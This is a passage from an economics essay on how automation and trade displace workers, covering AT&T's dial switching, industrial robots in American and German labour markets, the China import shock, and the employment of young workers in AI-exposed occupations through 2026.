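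Mechanising the remaining exchanges took nearly four more decades, mainly because they were small. Manual switching was costly in big cities, where the number of possible connections was very large, but quite cheap in small towns. By 1940 AT&T or its rivals had at least partly mechanised 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in the sample, but only 7 percent of those outside the top 500. The Depression and wartime copper shortages also slowed the work.

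AT&T may have automated slowly because, as a monopoly, it felt no urgency. Feigenbaum and Gross reply that regulators let AT&T use its investment in equipment to justify higher prices, which gave it a reason to automate. They add that automation took from 1912 to 1976 in Britain and from 1912 to 1991 in Australia. But state postal services ran the telephones in both countries, so these cases do not show how fast competing firms would have moved. Some small independent American companies adopted Strowger's switch well before AT&T, especially in rural areas where they could not easily staff an exchange all night.

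### One occupation or many

Feigenbaum and Gross expected similar obstacles to slow the adoption of AI. In the 2023 revision of the companion study, they argued that firms had adopted it quickly for self-contained jobs such as detecting fraud, and more slowly where it affected many other activities, as in health care. These obstacles may be weaker for AI than they were for AT&T. Customers could not use AT&T's switches without new telephones and new habits, whereas an AI system that can hold a conversation and read ordinary documents may fit into arrangements designed for people. Their model also suggests that where the obstacles do slow adoption, firms may eventually automate many connected tasks together, which would leave workers less time to adjust than the long delay suggests.

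The good outcome for later entrants depended on growing demand for typists, secretaries and waitresses. If machines had taken over typing and note-taking in the same years, the young women who became secretaries would have had to look for other work. AI systems already do much of this clerical work, so a similar group might now find typing and secretarial jobs closed to them. Some displaced operators also found work at exchanges in other cities because AT&T converted cities at different times, whereas firms everywhere can adopt the same AI system within months.

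Feigenbaum and Gross acknowledge that AI could affect a much larger share of all jobs, but argue that few occupations at risk today are as large as telephone operating was. They also point out that operators lost their work unusually abruptly, and that most workers now will have longer to prepare. That is reassuring only if AI spreads slowly enough for young people to choose other training, and the jobs they train for still exist when they finish.

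Their data include a rough test of what happens when other employers are not hiring. In cities that the first years of the Depression hit hardest, young women's employment did fall after a switch to dial, and the worse the local slump, the larger the fall. Young women also had more trouble finding other work in cities that relied heavily on manufacturing, which mostly employed men. A slump and widespread automation both leave a woman who loses one kind of work with fewer employers hiring elsewhere, but after a slump, spending can recover and bring the old jobs back.

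## Industrial robots in American and European labour markets

Industrial robots weld, paint, assemble and pack. Unlike AT&T's dial switches, which replaced workers in a single occupation, they spread through enough industries in the 1990s and 2000s for economists to estimate their effect on whole regions. The International Federation of Robotics, whose surveys of suppliers provide most of the data, counts a machine as a robot if it works without an operator and a factory can reprogram it for different tasks. This excludes looms, cranes and lifts. Between 1993 and 2007, firms added about one robot per thousand workers in the United States and 1.6 in western Europe. Carmakers had 38 percent of all robots and electronics firms another 15 percent.

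The best-known estimate, from Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* (2020), is that each additional robot reduced US employment by about three jobs. German researchers using nearly the same method found no net loss, and several studies of individual firms found that those buying robots took on more workers. These findings conflict partly because the countries differ and partly because the methods can measure different things.

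### When a robot raises wages

Acemoglu and Restrepo started from a more exact version of their task model, one that includes the price of robots. Each industry makes its product by carrying out a list of tasks in fixed proportions, since a car with all its welds and no paint is not finished. People can do every task, and robots can do those from 0 up to a point θ. A worker completes γL units of a task and earns W, while a robot completes γM units and costs R to rent. A unit of the task therefore costs W/γL with a worker and R/γM with a robot, and the proportion that the firm saves by using the robot is

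π = 1 − (R/γM) ÷ (W/γL)

If a robot does for $80 what a worker does for $100, π is 0.2. If π is below zero, the firm keeps its workers even though the technology exists.

Suppose that engineers now extend the range of tasks robots can do, so that θ rises by a small amount dθ. The industry's demand for labour, L, changes by

d ln L = −dθ/(1 − θ) + (1/α) d ln Y − (σ + 1/α − 1) d ln P

Here "d ln" means a proportional change, Y is the area's total output, P is the price of the industry's product, σ measures how readily buyers switch between products, and α is the share of the industry's costs spent on tasks done by people or robots. The remaining share, 1 − α, goes to other capital such as buildings and ordinary machinery.

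The first term is the displacement effect. If the share of tasks that robots can do rises from 20 to 24 percent, the share left to people falls from 80 to 76 percent, a loss of 5 percent of their work. The second term is the productivity effect, which works through the area's total output. The last term, which the simpler version left out, covers shifts in demand between industries. An industry that automates can lower its price and win customers from other industries, and it then needs more people for its remaining tasks.

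The balance of these effects is easiest to see in a stripped-down case: a closed economy with a fixed number of workers and a fixed amount of other capital, where robots are new and firms can rent as many as they like at the same price. The model then reduces to

change in wages = (π − (1 − α)) × share of tasks newly automated

Displaced workers move to the tasks that people still do, so the economy carries out more of every task. But it has no more buildings or ordinary machinery than before, so each additional hour of work is worth less. This lowers wages in proportion to 1 − α, while the saving π raises them.

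If α is two thirds and robots take over 3 percent of tasks, wages fall by 0.7 percent when robots cut the cost of those tasks by 10 percent, do not change when they cut it by a third, and rise by 0.8 percent when they cut it by 60 percent. Wages fall most, by nearly 1 percent, when robots are only slightly cheaper than workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so automation". Robohub's account of their later work includes self-checkout machines and call-centre systems among its examples of automation.

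In this model, workers are harmed only when robots move into new tasks. If engineers make robots better at tasks they already do, or if firms invest more in ordinary machinery, wages and employment always rise. This can be tested, because it implies that places where firms invested heavily in ordinary machinery should not have suffered the way robot-heavy places did.

### Estimating robots area by area

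The Federation records robots by country and industry and has no figures for particular towns. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore worked out how many robots each of 722 American commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work, would be expected to have:

exposure = sum over industries of (share of the area's workers in the industry × robots added per thousand workers in that industry)

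They also subtracted the robots that an industry would have added just by growing. If 20 percent of a town's workers make cars, and the car industry has added 30 robots per thousand workers while the town's other industries have added none, the town's exposure is 6 robots per thousand workers. Exposure is a prediction based on a town's mix of industries, so two towns with the same mix have the same exposure even if the car plant in one of them never bought a robot.

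Comparing these areas directly could mislead for two reasons. Carmakers might buy robots because strong unions have pushed up wages, and those wages might reduce employment even without robots. A local recession in Detroit might also change both employment and the decision to buy robots. To isolate adoption driven by improvements in robots, Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted American adoption in each industry from adoption in the same industry in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, all ahead of the United States in robotics. Local conditions in Detroit have little effect on what a Swedish car plant installs. They left out Germany because it was too far ahead to be a good guide to American industry. To keep recent changes out of the measure, they also used each area's mix of industries in 1970, before robots arrived.

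European firms adopted robots first largely because their countries were ageing faster and had fewer middle-aged production workers. This helps the method because those causes were unrelated to American labour demand. But the method cannot remove shocks that hit the same industries in both Europe and America, such as cheap imports from China. To address this, Acemoglu and Restrepo checked other explanations and found that the industries that adopted robots fastest were generally not those most exposed to Chinese or Mexican imports, offshoring or investment in computers. Employment and wages in the exposed areas had also not diverged from those elsewhere between 1970 and 1990. The data are rougher than the method, since about 30 percent of robots had no industry recorded and the American figures by industry begin only in 2004.

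### Six jobs locally, three nationally

Between 1990 and 2007, one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of an area's population in work by 0.39 percentage points and average wages by 0.77 percent, compared with an area without robots. That is about six fewer people in work for each robot, including people whose jobs no robot could do. Factory workers in routine manual jobs lost the most, but employment also fell in construction, shops and personal services, because displaced workers and their neighbours had less to spend. The car industry had the most robots, but it does not account for the result on its own. As the model predicts, Acemoglu and Restrepo found no such losses from other equipment, computers or higher productivity in general.

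Comparing areas leaves out the effects they share. When robots make cars cheaper, buyers in Florida have more money for other things, and some of the profit from a plant in Michigan goes to shareholders in New York. To include these gains, Acemoglu and Restrepo added trade between areas to the model. The estimated losses from one more robot per thousand workers then shrank to 0.2 percentage points of employment, or 3.3 jobs per robot, and 0.42 percent of wages. MIT Sloan, the business school of Acemoglu's university, puts the total loss at about 400,000 jobs.

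The local figures come fairly directly from the data. The national ones are less certain because they also depend on assumptions about how areas trade and who receives the profits, although only very large gains elsewhere could cancel six lost jobs per robot. The 400,000 jobs are also a modest share of a workforce of well over 100 million. The estimate still matters because this is one of the few cases where economists have measured a technology's whole effect on an area, and they found a net loss.

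### Germany kept its jobs

Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, applied almost the same method to 402 German districts between 1994 and 2014. Germany had far more robots than the United States. The average district had a predicted increase of 4.6 robots per thousand workers. The most exposed districts were the car towns of Wolfsburg, Dingolfing and Ingolstadt, where Volkswagen, BMW and Audi have plants. German social security records let the researchers follow individual workers from job to job, which American census data do not.

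They found displacement in manufacturing about half as large as in the American study, and growth in other sectors that made up for it.

| Estimate | Period | Change in jobs per added robot |
|---|---|---|
| United States, local | 1990–2007 | about −6 |
| United States, national (modelled) | 1990–2007 | −3.3 |
| Germany, manufacturing | 1994–2014 | −1.7 |
| Germany, other sectors | 1994–2014 | +2.0 |
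| Germany, total | 1994–2014 | +0.3 |

The estimates in the last three rows are imprecise. Dauth and colleagues report two margins of error. A net loss of about two jobs per robot would fit the German data on the narrower margin, and a loss of about four would fit on the wider one, but a loss of six, as in American commuting zones, would fit on neither. It is therefore safe to conclude that Germany avoided the American outcome, though it may still have lost some jobs.

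Almost all the new jobs were in services that firms buy from other firms, such as information technology, cleaning and security. Employment in hotels, restaurants and hairdressers hardly changed, whereas in the United States personal services shrank along with the factories. Dauth and colleagues point out that German firms introduced robots without mass layoffs, so local shops did not suddenly lose their customers. The new jobs also came mainly from robots in the car industry. Germany exports many cars, and a firm that can sell its extra output abroad has more reason to expand. Not every country can expand its exports this way at once, so the German result is a doubtful guide to a technology that all countries adopt together. The services that grew also include clerical and technical work that robots could not do, and AI systems can already do a good deal of it.

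Workers who already had factory jobs mostly kept them. In German districts with more robots, they were more likely to stay at the same plant, often in a new occupation with better pay and less routine work. German law makes dismissals expensive, and Dauth and colleagues suggest that this gave employers a reason to retrain workers whose tasks robots had taken over. Manufacturers cut jobs mainly by hiring fewer newcomers, protecting existing staff as AT&T had after it introduced dialling. Young people who would once have started in a factory began in services instead, and more of them went to university rather than into vocational training.

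Unions and employment law may explain part of the difference between the two countries, since displacement within Germany was greater where unions were weaker, but they cannot explain all of it. Technequality, a European research project, compared France, Germany, Sweden, Denmark, Finland and Spain and found that growth in other sectors seems to have offset the lost jobs in most of them. It also found that the Scandinavian countries adjusted differently from one another despite having similar labour-market institutions.

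Stable employment does not mean that workers kept their share of income. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2018) reported in *Adjusting to Robots*, an earlier account of the German research, that robots raised productivity but lowered wages and the labour share. The 2021 paper finds only a small and statistically uncertain effect on average wages, so the earlier wage finding is weak evidence. Still, a country can replace every lost factory job with a service job and pay workers a smaller share of its income. Counting jobs would then miss the change that matters most for gradual disempowerment.

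### Growing firms in a shrinking industry

In a pioneering 2018 study, Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels compared industries in 17 countries and found that greater use of robots raised productivity and wages and had no clear effect on total employment, although low-skilled workers' share of employment fell. The difference from the American result is smaller than it looks, because a comparison between industries leaves out effects elsewhere in the economy. If a restaurant near a car plant closes because the plant has stopped hiring, the waiters' lost jobs do not appear in the car industry's figures. Dauth and colleagues add that a net effect of zero can conceal large losses and gains, as it did in Germany.

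Research on individual firms is more favourable to robots. Dauth and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Michael Koch and colleagues, which found that Spanish firms created jobs after investing in robots. Another 2019 study, by James Bessen and colleagues, found that workers, especially older ones, were more likely to leave firms that had invested in automation. The two findings do not directly contradict each other, because the second study covered more kinds of automation than robots, and a firm can increase its total workforce while losing many of its existing workers.

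An adopting firm can also grow while its industry shrinks. Imagine two firms that each employ 100 people to make 1,000 chairs. One buys robots and now needs 70 people per 1,000 chairs. It cuts its price, sells 1,500 chairs and employs 105 people. Its rival sells only 700 and keeps 70 people. Buyers get 2,200 chairs instead of 2,000, but the industry employs 175 people instead of 200. An economist who looked only at the adopter would conclude that robots created five jobs. One who compared the two firms would put the gain at 35, because the comparison would treat the rival's 30 layoffs as evidence in favour of robots, even though robots caused them.

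In 2020, Daron Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Pascual Restrepo reported that French manufacturers that bought robots expanded, but their competitors shrank by more, and employment in the industry as a whole fell. Firms already doing well are also the most likely to buy expensive machines, so some of the growth after a purchase would have happened without it.

Area studies count both the firm that adopts robots and the rival that loses business to it if they are in the same town, along with the restaurants that depend on their workers. If the rival is 500 miles away, its layoffs count against another area. Only a national estimate can include the rival wherever it is, as well as the buyers who pay less for the goods. That estimate is the hardest to obtain because it requires a model as well as data. Firm-level evidence is of little help on this question, but it does explain why managers and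 workers can honestly disagree about robots. A manager whose firm has automated will usually see it hiring, while many of the people who lose work never had a robot in their workplace.

### When displaced workers compete with others

Apart from the fall in local spending, displaced workers affect other groups of workers by competing with them for jobs, as when machine operators look for work in warehouses and push down pay there.

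Suppose that 100 machine operators and 100 warehouse workers each do work worth 100 a year to employers, and that machines take over a fifth of the operators' work with no gain in productivity. If the operators can do nothing else, they share the remaining work, worth 8,000, and their pay falls by 20 percent, while warehouse workers lose nothing. If operators can easily move into warehouses, all 200 workers compete for work worth 18,000, and everyone's pay falls by 10 percent. The total loss to workers is the same in both cases. Mobility reduces the loss to the workers whom the machines replaced, but it lowers the pay of others whose own tasks have not changed.

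Spillovers like this one, or like the crowding of British handloom weaving, also make the harm harder to measure. An economist who compared operators' pay with warehouse workers' pay would find a gap of 20 percent in the first case and none in the second, even though everybody in the second case had become poorer. The American robot study partly avoids the problem by measuring average pay and employment for everyone in an area, which includes warehouse workers' losses.

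Acemoglu and Restrepo built these effects into a later paper on the whole United States, *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022), which covers all kinds of automation, including software. They divided workers into 500 groups by characteristics such as education, age and sex, and estimated how much of each group's work had been taken over by machines. Groups that had specialised in routine jobs in fast-automating industries fell behind the others in pay. In Robohub, Acemoglu says that the amount of work taken over by machines alone explains 50 to 70 percent of the change in inequality between groups from 1980 to about 2016.

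The estimate depends on several assumptions. Nobody has a record of every task that American firms automated over 36 years, so Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred automation largely from falls in each industry's labour share. They then assumed that within an industry the losses fell on people in routine jobs, which follow set procedures, in proportion to how many of those jobs each group held. But a labour share can also fall because unions have weakened or because a few dominant firms can charge more. Acemoglu and Restrepo adjusted for both and still found a link between automation and pay, though the adjustment depends on how accurately union strength and market power were measured. Economists still disagree about how much of the rise in inequality is due to technology and how much to institutions such as collective bargaining and the minimum wage.

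The comparison shows which groups fell behind in relative pay, but finding out whether automation made them poorer in absolute terms requires a further assumption about how much money it saved. Small savings would fit the American experience, in which inequality grew a great deal while productivity grew slowly. This is so-so automation in the task model, where machines displace many workers and make the country only a little richer.

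The figure of 50 to 70 percent covers differences between groups, such as graduates and people who left school early. It leaves out income from owning shares and differences among people of the same age and education. In Germany, leaving out differences within these groups would hide most of the effect. Dauth and colleagues found that robots affected workers with and without university degrees about equally, and that average earnings among manufacturing workers hardly changed. But people who stayed at their original plant earned more than they otherwise would have, while similar people who had to leave their plant, or manufacturing altogether, suffered large losses and did not easily recover.

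## How the loss of factory jobs to Chinese imports spread through American regions

In the 1990s and 2000s, many American factories shed workers because of cheap imports from China. Trade rather than automation caused these losses, but they are the best-measured example of job losses spreading from one market to others. When a furniture plant in North Carolina closes, its suppliers lose a customer and its workers spend less in local shops, whether the work has gone to a robot or to a factory abroad. An important difference is that Chinese workers, unlike robots, earned wages they could spend, and China bought more from the rest of the world as it grew.

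### A shock that economists expected to be mild

China extended its market reforms to foreign trade and investment in 1992 and joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Its share of the world's manufacturing exports rose from 3.1 percent in 1991 to 17.6 percent in 2015 (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021, *On the Persistence of the China Shock*). Most economists had expected Chinese competition to do little lasting harm to American workers. If people moved easily between industries and regions, the closure of furniture factories around Hickory, North Carolina, would slightly lower pay for similar workers everywhere, leaving a former furniture worker no worse off than a shop assistant in Houston or Miami.

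Autor, Dorn and Hanson had tested this expectation eight years earlier in *The China Syndrome* (2013), using the method that Acemoglu and Restrepo later adapted to robots. They compared American commuting zones by how much their industries competed with Chinese goods, and used other rich countries' imports from China to predict each American industry's. Between 1990 and 2007, areas with more exposed industries had higher unemployment, lower wages and fewer people in the labour force. They conservatively attributed a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment to Chinese competition. The South Atlantic states and the Deep South were among the regions it hit hardest, according to MIT's *Q&A* with Autor.

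### Suppliers, customers and local shops

Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2016), in *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s*, divided the effect on national employment into four parts:

national effect = direct losses + effects on linked industries + reallocation + change in demand

Between 1999 and 2011, growth in Chinese imports eliminated about 560,000 American jobs in industries whose products compete with Chinese goods. These direct losses made up about a tenth of the fall in American manufacturing employment, from 17.2 million to 11.4 million.

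Linked industries are the suppliers and customers of the exposed ones. American iron-ore mines, for example, sold 83 percent of their output to manufacturers, so they lost sales when factories closed, although nobody was importing Chinese ore in their place. Acemoglu and colleagues measured a supplier's exposure by averaging over its customers:

supplier's exposure = sum over customer industries of (share of the supplier's sales going to that industry × rise in Chinese imports there as a share of the American market)

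Suppose a sawmill sells half its timber to furniture makers. If Chinese imports take another 20 percent of the furniture market, the sawmill's exposure is half of that, or 10 percentage points. The same calculation was repeated for customers' customers, and so on along the chain. Including suppliers brought the loss to 1.98 million jobs, more than three times the direct loss, and half of those jobs were outside manufacturing.

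The effect on customers was unclear, because the estimates were imprecise and changed sign from one version to the next. A company that buys parts may suffer when its American supplier closes, but it can also buy cheaper parts from China.

The figure of 1.98 million fell to 1.27 million when the researchers compared only industries within the same broad branch of manufacturing. They argue that this version may understate the job losses. A maker of women's blouses that sees imports ruining dressmakers might cut jobs before Chinese blouses arrive, and a comparison between the two would miss those cuts. The industries that later faced Chinese competition had not been losing jobs unusually fast in the 1970s or 1980s, which supports the researchers' general finding.

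The last two parts of the equation have opposite effects on local employment. If imports close a town's toy and shoe factories, its house builders can hire the workers who lost their jobs, which is reallocation. But families with less income put off moving house or adding a bedroom, so the builders have less work to offer. Comparing commuting zones, Acemoglu and colleagues found almost no change in employment in industries that did not face Chinese competition. They think lower local spending cancelled out whatever reallocation took place. Economists who model AI-driven layoffs worry about the same fall in spending.

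They estimate from these local comparisons that 2.4 million jobs were lost between 1999 and 2011. This figure can't be added to the 1.98 million because both include many of the same jobs. The local estimate leaves out jobs lost at suppliers in distant towns, and the industry estimate leaves out those lost at restaurants and builders near a closed factory.

### House prices, taxes, marriage and health

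The losses also affected people who had never worked in a factory. In their review of other research, Autor and colleagues report that house prices and tax receipts fell in exposed areas. American local governments depend heavily on property taxes, so they had less money for public services just as more residents needed help. Poverty rose among children and adults, more children lived with a single parent, and more people died from drug- and alcohol-related causes.

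Government benefits replaced little of the lost income. The 2013 paper found that payments for unemployment, disability, retirement and health care rose sharply in exposed areas. The 2021 paper, which covers the years to 2019, describes the increase as modest. Most of it came through Social Security, which pays pensions and disability benefits, and Medicare, the public health insurance mainly for older people. Much less came through programmes that retrain workers or support them between jobs.

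Most of the research on families and health covers only the years up to 2007. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) say in *Places versus people* that nobody yet knows whether the higher death rates lasted or what happened to the children who grew up in these places.

### The jobs came back, but mostly for other people

Chinese competition stopped intensifying around 2010, but the 2021 paper found that exposed areas had not recovered by 2019. Their manufacturing employment was still falling, and 86 percent of the loss showed up as a lower share of adults in work. Areas with few university graduates, or with most of their factories in a few industries, did worst. Coal regions also still had unusually low employment more than 25 years after the industry began to decline in 1980, though the effects of Chinese competition were larger.

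Autor and colleagues revised this account in their 2025 study. They linked employers' records to census and tax data for workers in 43 states, so they could see who held each job as well as how many jobs there were. The table gives their estimates of the difference between an area with average exposure to Chinese imports and one much more exposed (by one standard deviation). The first three rows are percentages of the working-age population in 2000, and the last is in percentage points.

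| Change since 2000 | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Factory jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Share of adults in work | −1.4 | about −1 |

By 2019, exposed places had gained more jobs than other places, but a smaller share of their adults seemed to be working. This was possible because their populations also grew. For example, if a town has 1,000 working-age adults and 700 of them have jobs, adding 50 adults and 21 jobs raises employment to 721 but lowers the share in work from 70 percent to under 69 percent. The final figure in the table is less certain than the others because the fall in the share of adults in work was no longer statistically significant by 2019.

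Factory workers moving into other local work accounted for only 6 percent of the growth in jobs outside manufacturing. Most of the growth came from people who had been under 18 in 2000 and from immigrants taking their first recorded American job. Women, Hispanic Americans and university graduates were heavily represented among the newcomers. More than half of the growth was in health care and education, followed by shops, restaurants and hotels. All the net growth was in industries that pay less than average for workers of the same ability.

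Autor and colleagues conclude that the places recovered and the original workers did not, though the workers' lasting losses were mostly in the quality of their jobs. People who had worked in manufacturing in 2000 were about one percentage point less likely to have a job in 2010 if they came from an exposed area, but most of that gap had closed by 2019. They were still more likely to have left manufacturing for local service jobs and less likely to reach the top third of earners. Lower-paid workers had the most trouble staying in work. Even people on middling pay who kept factory jobs in the same area were less likely to advance.

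Exposed workers also moved away less than others, which surprised economists, whose models usually assume that people leave declining places. Autor and colleagues offer three possible reasons but cannot choose between them. Family ties and lack of money may have kept people at home, benefits and falling housing costs may have made staying cheaper, and the places where their skills would have been useful may also have been losing factories.

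Manufacturing shrank mostly because fewer young people entered it, especially white American-born men without degrees. AT&T and German manufacturers had also cut jobs by hiring fewer young people. In the American areas exposed to Chinese imports, though, job growth for people without degrees was in low-paying industries.

The recovery may also have depended on money from elsewhere. Former factory workers grew old where they were, and Autor and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that these workers' Social Security and Medicare benefits paid for many of the new health-care jobs. If so, workers and firms across the country were supporting the exposed towns through federal taxes. This support works when a shock spares some regions, but it would be under much greater strain if AI displaced workers in most regions at once.

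### What regional comparisons cannot show

As with robots, comparing areas misses any effect they all share, so none of these comparisons alone can show how trade with China affected the United States as a whole.

Regional data can show how much worse employment fared in exposed places than in others, but not how much it changed overall. Suppose that employment falls by 8 percent in an exposed town and rises by 2 percent in an unexposed one, because cheaper imports leave people there with more to spend. Now suppose instead that it falls by 12 percent in the first town and by 2 percent in the second, because the slump has reduced orders everywhere. The difference between the towns is 10 points in both cases, but their average loss is 3 percent in the first case and 7 percent in the second. According to an article from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that favours free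 markets, people have widely misread the China research as measuring the overall effect, partly because of questionable claims in the papers themselves.

To estimate national effects, economists build models that include both trade and movement between regions. *Trade and Labor Market Dynamics* (Caliendo, Dvorkin and Parro, 2019) uses a model in which households face barriers to moving between more than a thousand labour markets, each made up of one industry in one state. In this model, Chinese competition eliminated about 0.55 million manufacturing jobs, 16 percent of the decline between 2000 and 2007, but the country as a whole gained. An earlier version, *The Impact of Trade on Labor Market Dynamics* (2015), estimated that trade with China eliminated about 1 million jobs and raised Americans' welfare by 0.2 percent in the short run and 6.7 percent in the long run.

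| Estimate | Period | Jobs lost |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and colleagues, exposed factories only | 1999–2011 | 0.56 million |
| The same, with suppliers | 1999–2011 | 1.98 million |
| The same, with suppliers, within broad branches of manufacturing | 1999–2011 | 1.27 million |
| Acemoglu and colleagues, local areas | 1999–2011 | 2.4 million |
| Caliendo and colleagues, manufacturing only | 2000–2007 | 0.55 million |

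The national gains come partly from lower prices, which benefit people in every region. Exports matter too. A 2019 study by Robert Feenstra and others found that trade had on balance increased American manufacturing employment in the 2000s. Autor and colleagues, who cite the study, doubt that this fits with the steep decline in that employment, though it could have fallen further without exports. Other countries' experience suggests that exports made a difference, as Germany and Switzerland sold much more to China and lost fewer factory jobs than the United States and Britain. In Japan, areas that imported many parts from China gained jobs.

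Autor and colleagues accept that free trade raises national output, and Hanson says the question is how to keep it from creating "concentrated pockets of hardship". In a published comment on the 2021 paper, Bertrand (2021) asked how much of the national decline in manufacturing China explains, but did not think this made the local damage less important.

The main disagreement is about how unevenly the gains and losses fell. The standard models produce regional income differences only a quarter as large as those in the data. When Autor and colleagues combined the regional data with generous estimates of how much imports had lowered consumer prices, average real income still appeared to have fallen in a substantial share of commuting zones. The models probably understate the harm because many assume that people move to better places or find new work fairly quickly, and the 2025 study found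 that they mostly did not. Ugolini and Verma (2025), in *An Econometric Framework for General Equilibrium Analysis of Trade Shocks*, try to bring the two approaches closer by estimating how the shock changed each region's access to buyers elsewhere in the country.

An economy can therefore grow while some of its regions become poorer for decades. The national gain alone does not rule out gradual disempowerment, since relative disempowerment can happen while an economy grows richer. But the China shock does not show a general loss of economic influence, because people elsewhere kept their jobs and bought cheaper goods.

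### Displaced workers at the ballot box

Research in the United States and Europe has linked import competition to greater support for political extremes, especially on the right. Autor and colleagues think this may be partly because factory job losses fell heavily on white American-born men without degrees, whose share of the workforce in exposed areas shrank steadily up to 2019. New workers in those areas were more often women, immigrants or Hispanic Americans.

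Economists have found similar patterns with robots. In 2018, Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen reported that the Republican candidate did better in the 2016 presidential election in areas with greater exposure to robots. They calculated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted Democratic if that exposure had not increased in the preceding years. But the margin in each state was under one percentage point, so many small influences could have changed the result.

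Regional results also don't show whether the people who changed their vote were displaced workers or neighbours who still had jobs and disliked what was happening to the town. A 2021 study by Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig gets closer to an answer with survey data on individuals in 13 western European countries. For each person, they estimated which jobs someone with the same background would have held before robots spread, and how easily machines could do those jobs. People who were more exposed by this measure were more likely to support the radical right.

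These votes are a form of explicit influence, which people keep when they lose their jobs. Exposed workers mostly stayed where they were, so their votes were concentrated in particular places, which can make a region more valuable to politicians. Candidates in both America and Europe campaigned on these workers' grievances, which gives some support to Jedlička's objection that people push back.

There is much less evidence that the votes improved the workers' economic position. From 2018 the American government put new tariffs on Chinese goods, but Autor and colleagues conclude from recent research that tariffs do not seem to reduce joblessness in the regions that lost factories. The main public support for those regions came from Social Security and Medicare, which Congress had created decades earlier. Displaced workers may have helped choose governments without gaining much control over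 what happened to their towns.

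## Young workers in AI-exposed jobs since 2022

Generative AI produces text, code and images on request, so it can do parts of office work that industrial robots could not. Most people first encountered it through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Four years later, economists have found a shortfall in US employment among people in their early twenties, in occupations such as software development and customer service where AI can do much of a beginner's work. They still disagree about how much of that shortfall AI caused, and they have found no general loss of American jobs that they can attribute to it.

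### The Stanford payroll study

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. The three Stanford economists suggest that young workers may give an early warning, like the canaries that miners once took underground because gas would harm the birds first. The monthly records show each worker's firm, occupation, age and pay. The economists kept only firms that had used ADP throughout the period, so that changes in ADP's client list would not look like changes in employment. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the results every month, covers 25,000 such firms, which employed 4.6 million people in November 2022.

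Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted occupations (more than 730 in the dashboard) into five groups by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. Software developers and customer service representatives are in the most exposed group, and home health aides are near the bottom. Each group contains the same number of occupations, but the most exposed group employed 38 percent of the people in the sample and the least exposed only 6 percent.

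The economists then compared how employment of people aged 22 to 25 changed in exposed and less exposed occupations. Their published estimates of the shortfall in exposed jobs rose from 13 to 16 to 19 percent, but the last measures something different from the first two.

| Data up to | Comparison | Shortfall, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Most exposed fifth against least exposed, with firm controls | 13% |
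| Autumn 2025 | The same | 16% |
| July 2025 | Two most exposed fifths against the other three, no firm controls | 15% |
| June 2026 | The same | 19% |

The estimates with firm controls compare workers in the same firm in the same month. If a bank stops all hiring because borrowing has become expensive, it takes on fewer young programmers and fewer young security guards, and the comparison removes the effect common to both groups.

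The 19 percent figure compares how employment of 22- to 25-year-olds changed in more and less exposed occupations. Between November 2022 and June 2026, it fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young people in the exposed jobs at the start, there were about 89 in June 2026, and there would have been about 110 if employment in those jobs had grown as fast as in the rest. The difference of 21 is 19 percent of 110, and nearly half of it comes from growth in the less exposed jobs.

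Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, compare the 19 percent gap with 15 percent a year earlier, a widening of four points on that measure. They also report that, after they improved their data processing, the estimates with firm controls still pointed the same way but varied more with the details of the calculation. This weakens the study, because those controls were its best check on whether young programmers simply worked for firms in trouble. The gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys, particularly in education, health care and public administration, although US government records of employment by age and industry show a broadly similar pattern.

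Some details of the pattern do suggest that AI is a cause. Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, publishes data on whether people in each occupation hand whole tasks to Claude or work on them with it. Young people's employment has fallen mainly in occupations where users hand tasks over. The dashboard shows no clear link between the share of collaborative use and young people's employment. The losses are also greatest in work that relies on knowledge found in textbooks and written procedures, which is the kind of knowledge that AI systems learn from text. Employment of experienced workers has grown in occupations that depend on knowledge gained through practice.

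In the most exposed fifth of occupations, young women's employment has shrunk by 4.5 percent a year since November 2022, compared with 2.5 percent for men of the same age. Women's employment has also grown more slowly in the least exposed fifth, by 1.3 percent a year compared with 2.7 percent for men, so the dashboard attributes the AI-related difference mostly to the kinds of jobs women hold. About 44 percent of the women in the sample work in the most exposed fifth, compared with 32 percent of the men.

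Base pay has hardly diverged between exposed and less exposed workers. Firms may find it easier to leave a post empty than to cut its salary, in which case wages would be a late sign of falling demand. The pay data also leave out bonuses and shares, which matter a great deal in software.

### Total employment

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread displacement across the economy, and official figures are consistent with this. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026 (IBTimes UK, *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%*), and the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates for September and October by a combined 78,000. Economists had expected a gain of 90,000 (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). Unemployment fell from 4.1 to 4.0 percent, mainly because 178,000 people left the labour force.

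The labour market is weak, but the figures don't look like mass replacement of workers. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), the official release for October, a monthly payroll change of less than about 122,000 is too small to distinguish from zero. Professional and business services, which include much of the office work that AI can do, added 269,000 jobs in the year to October. The information industry, which includes software publishing, lost about 33,000 between August and October. Unemployment among people aged 25 and over with a degree was only 2.6 percent, but that figure excludes most of the age group in which the payroll study found its gap.

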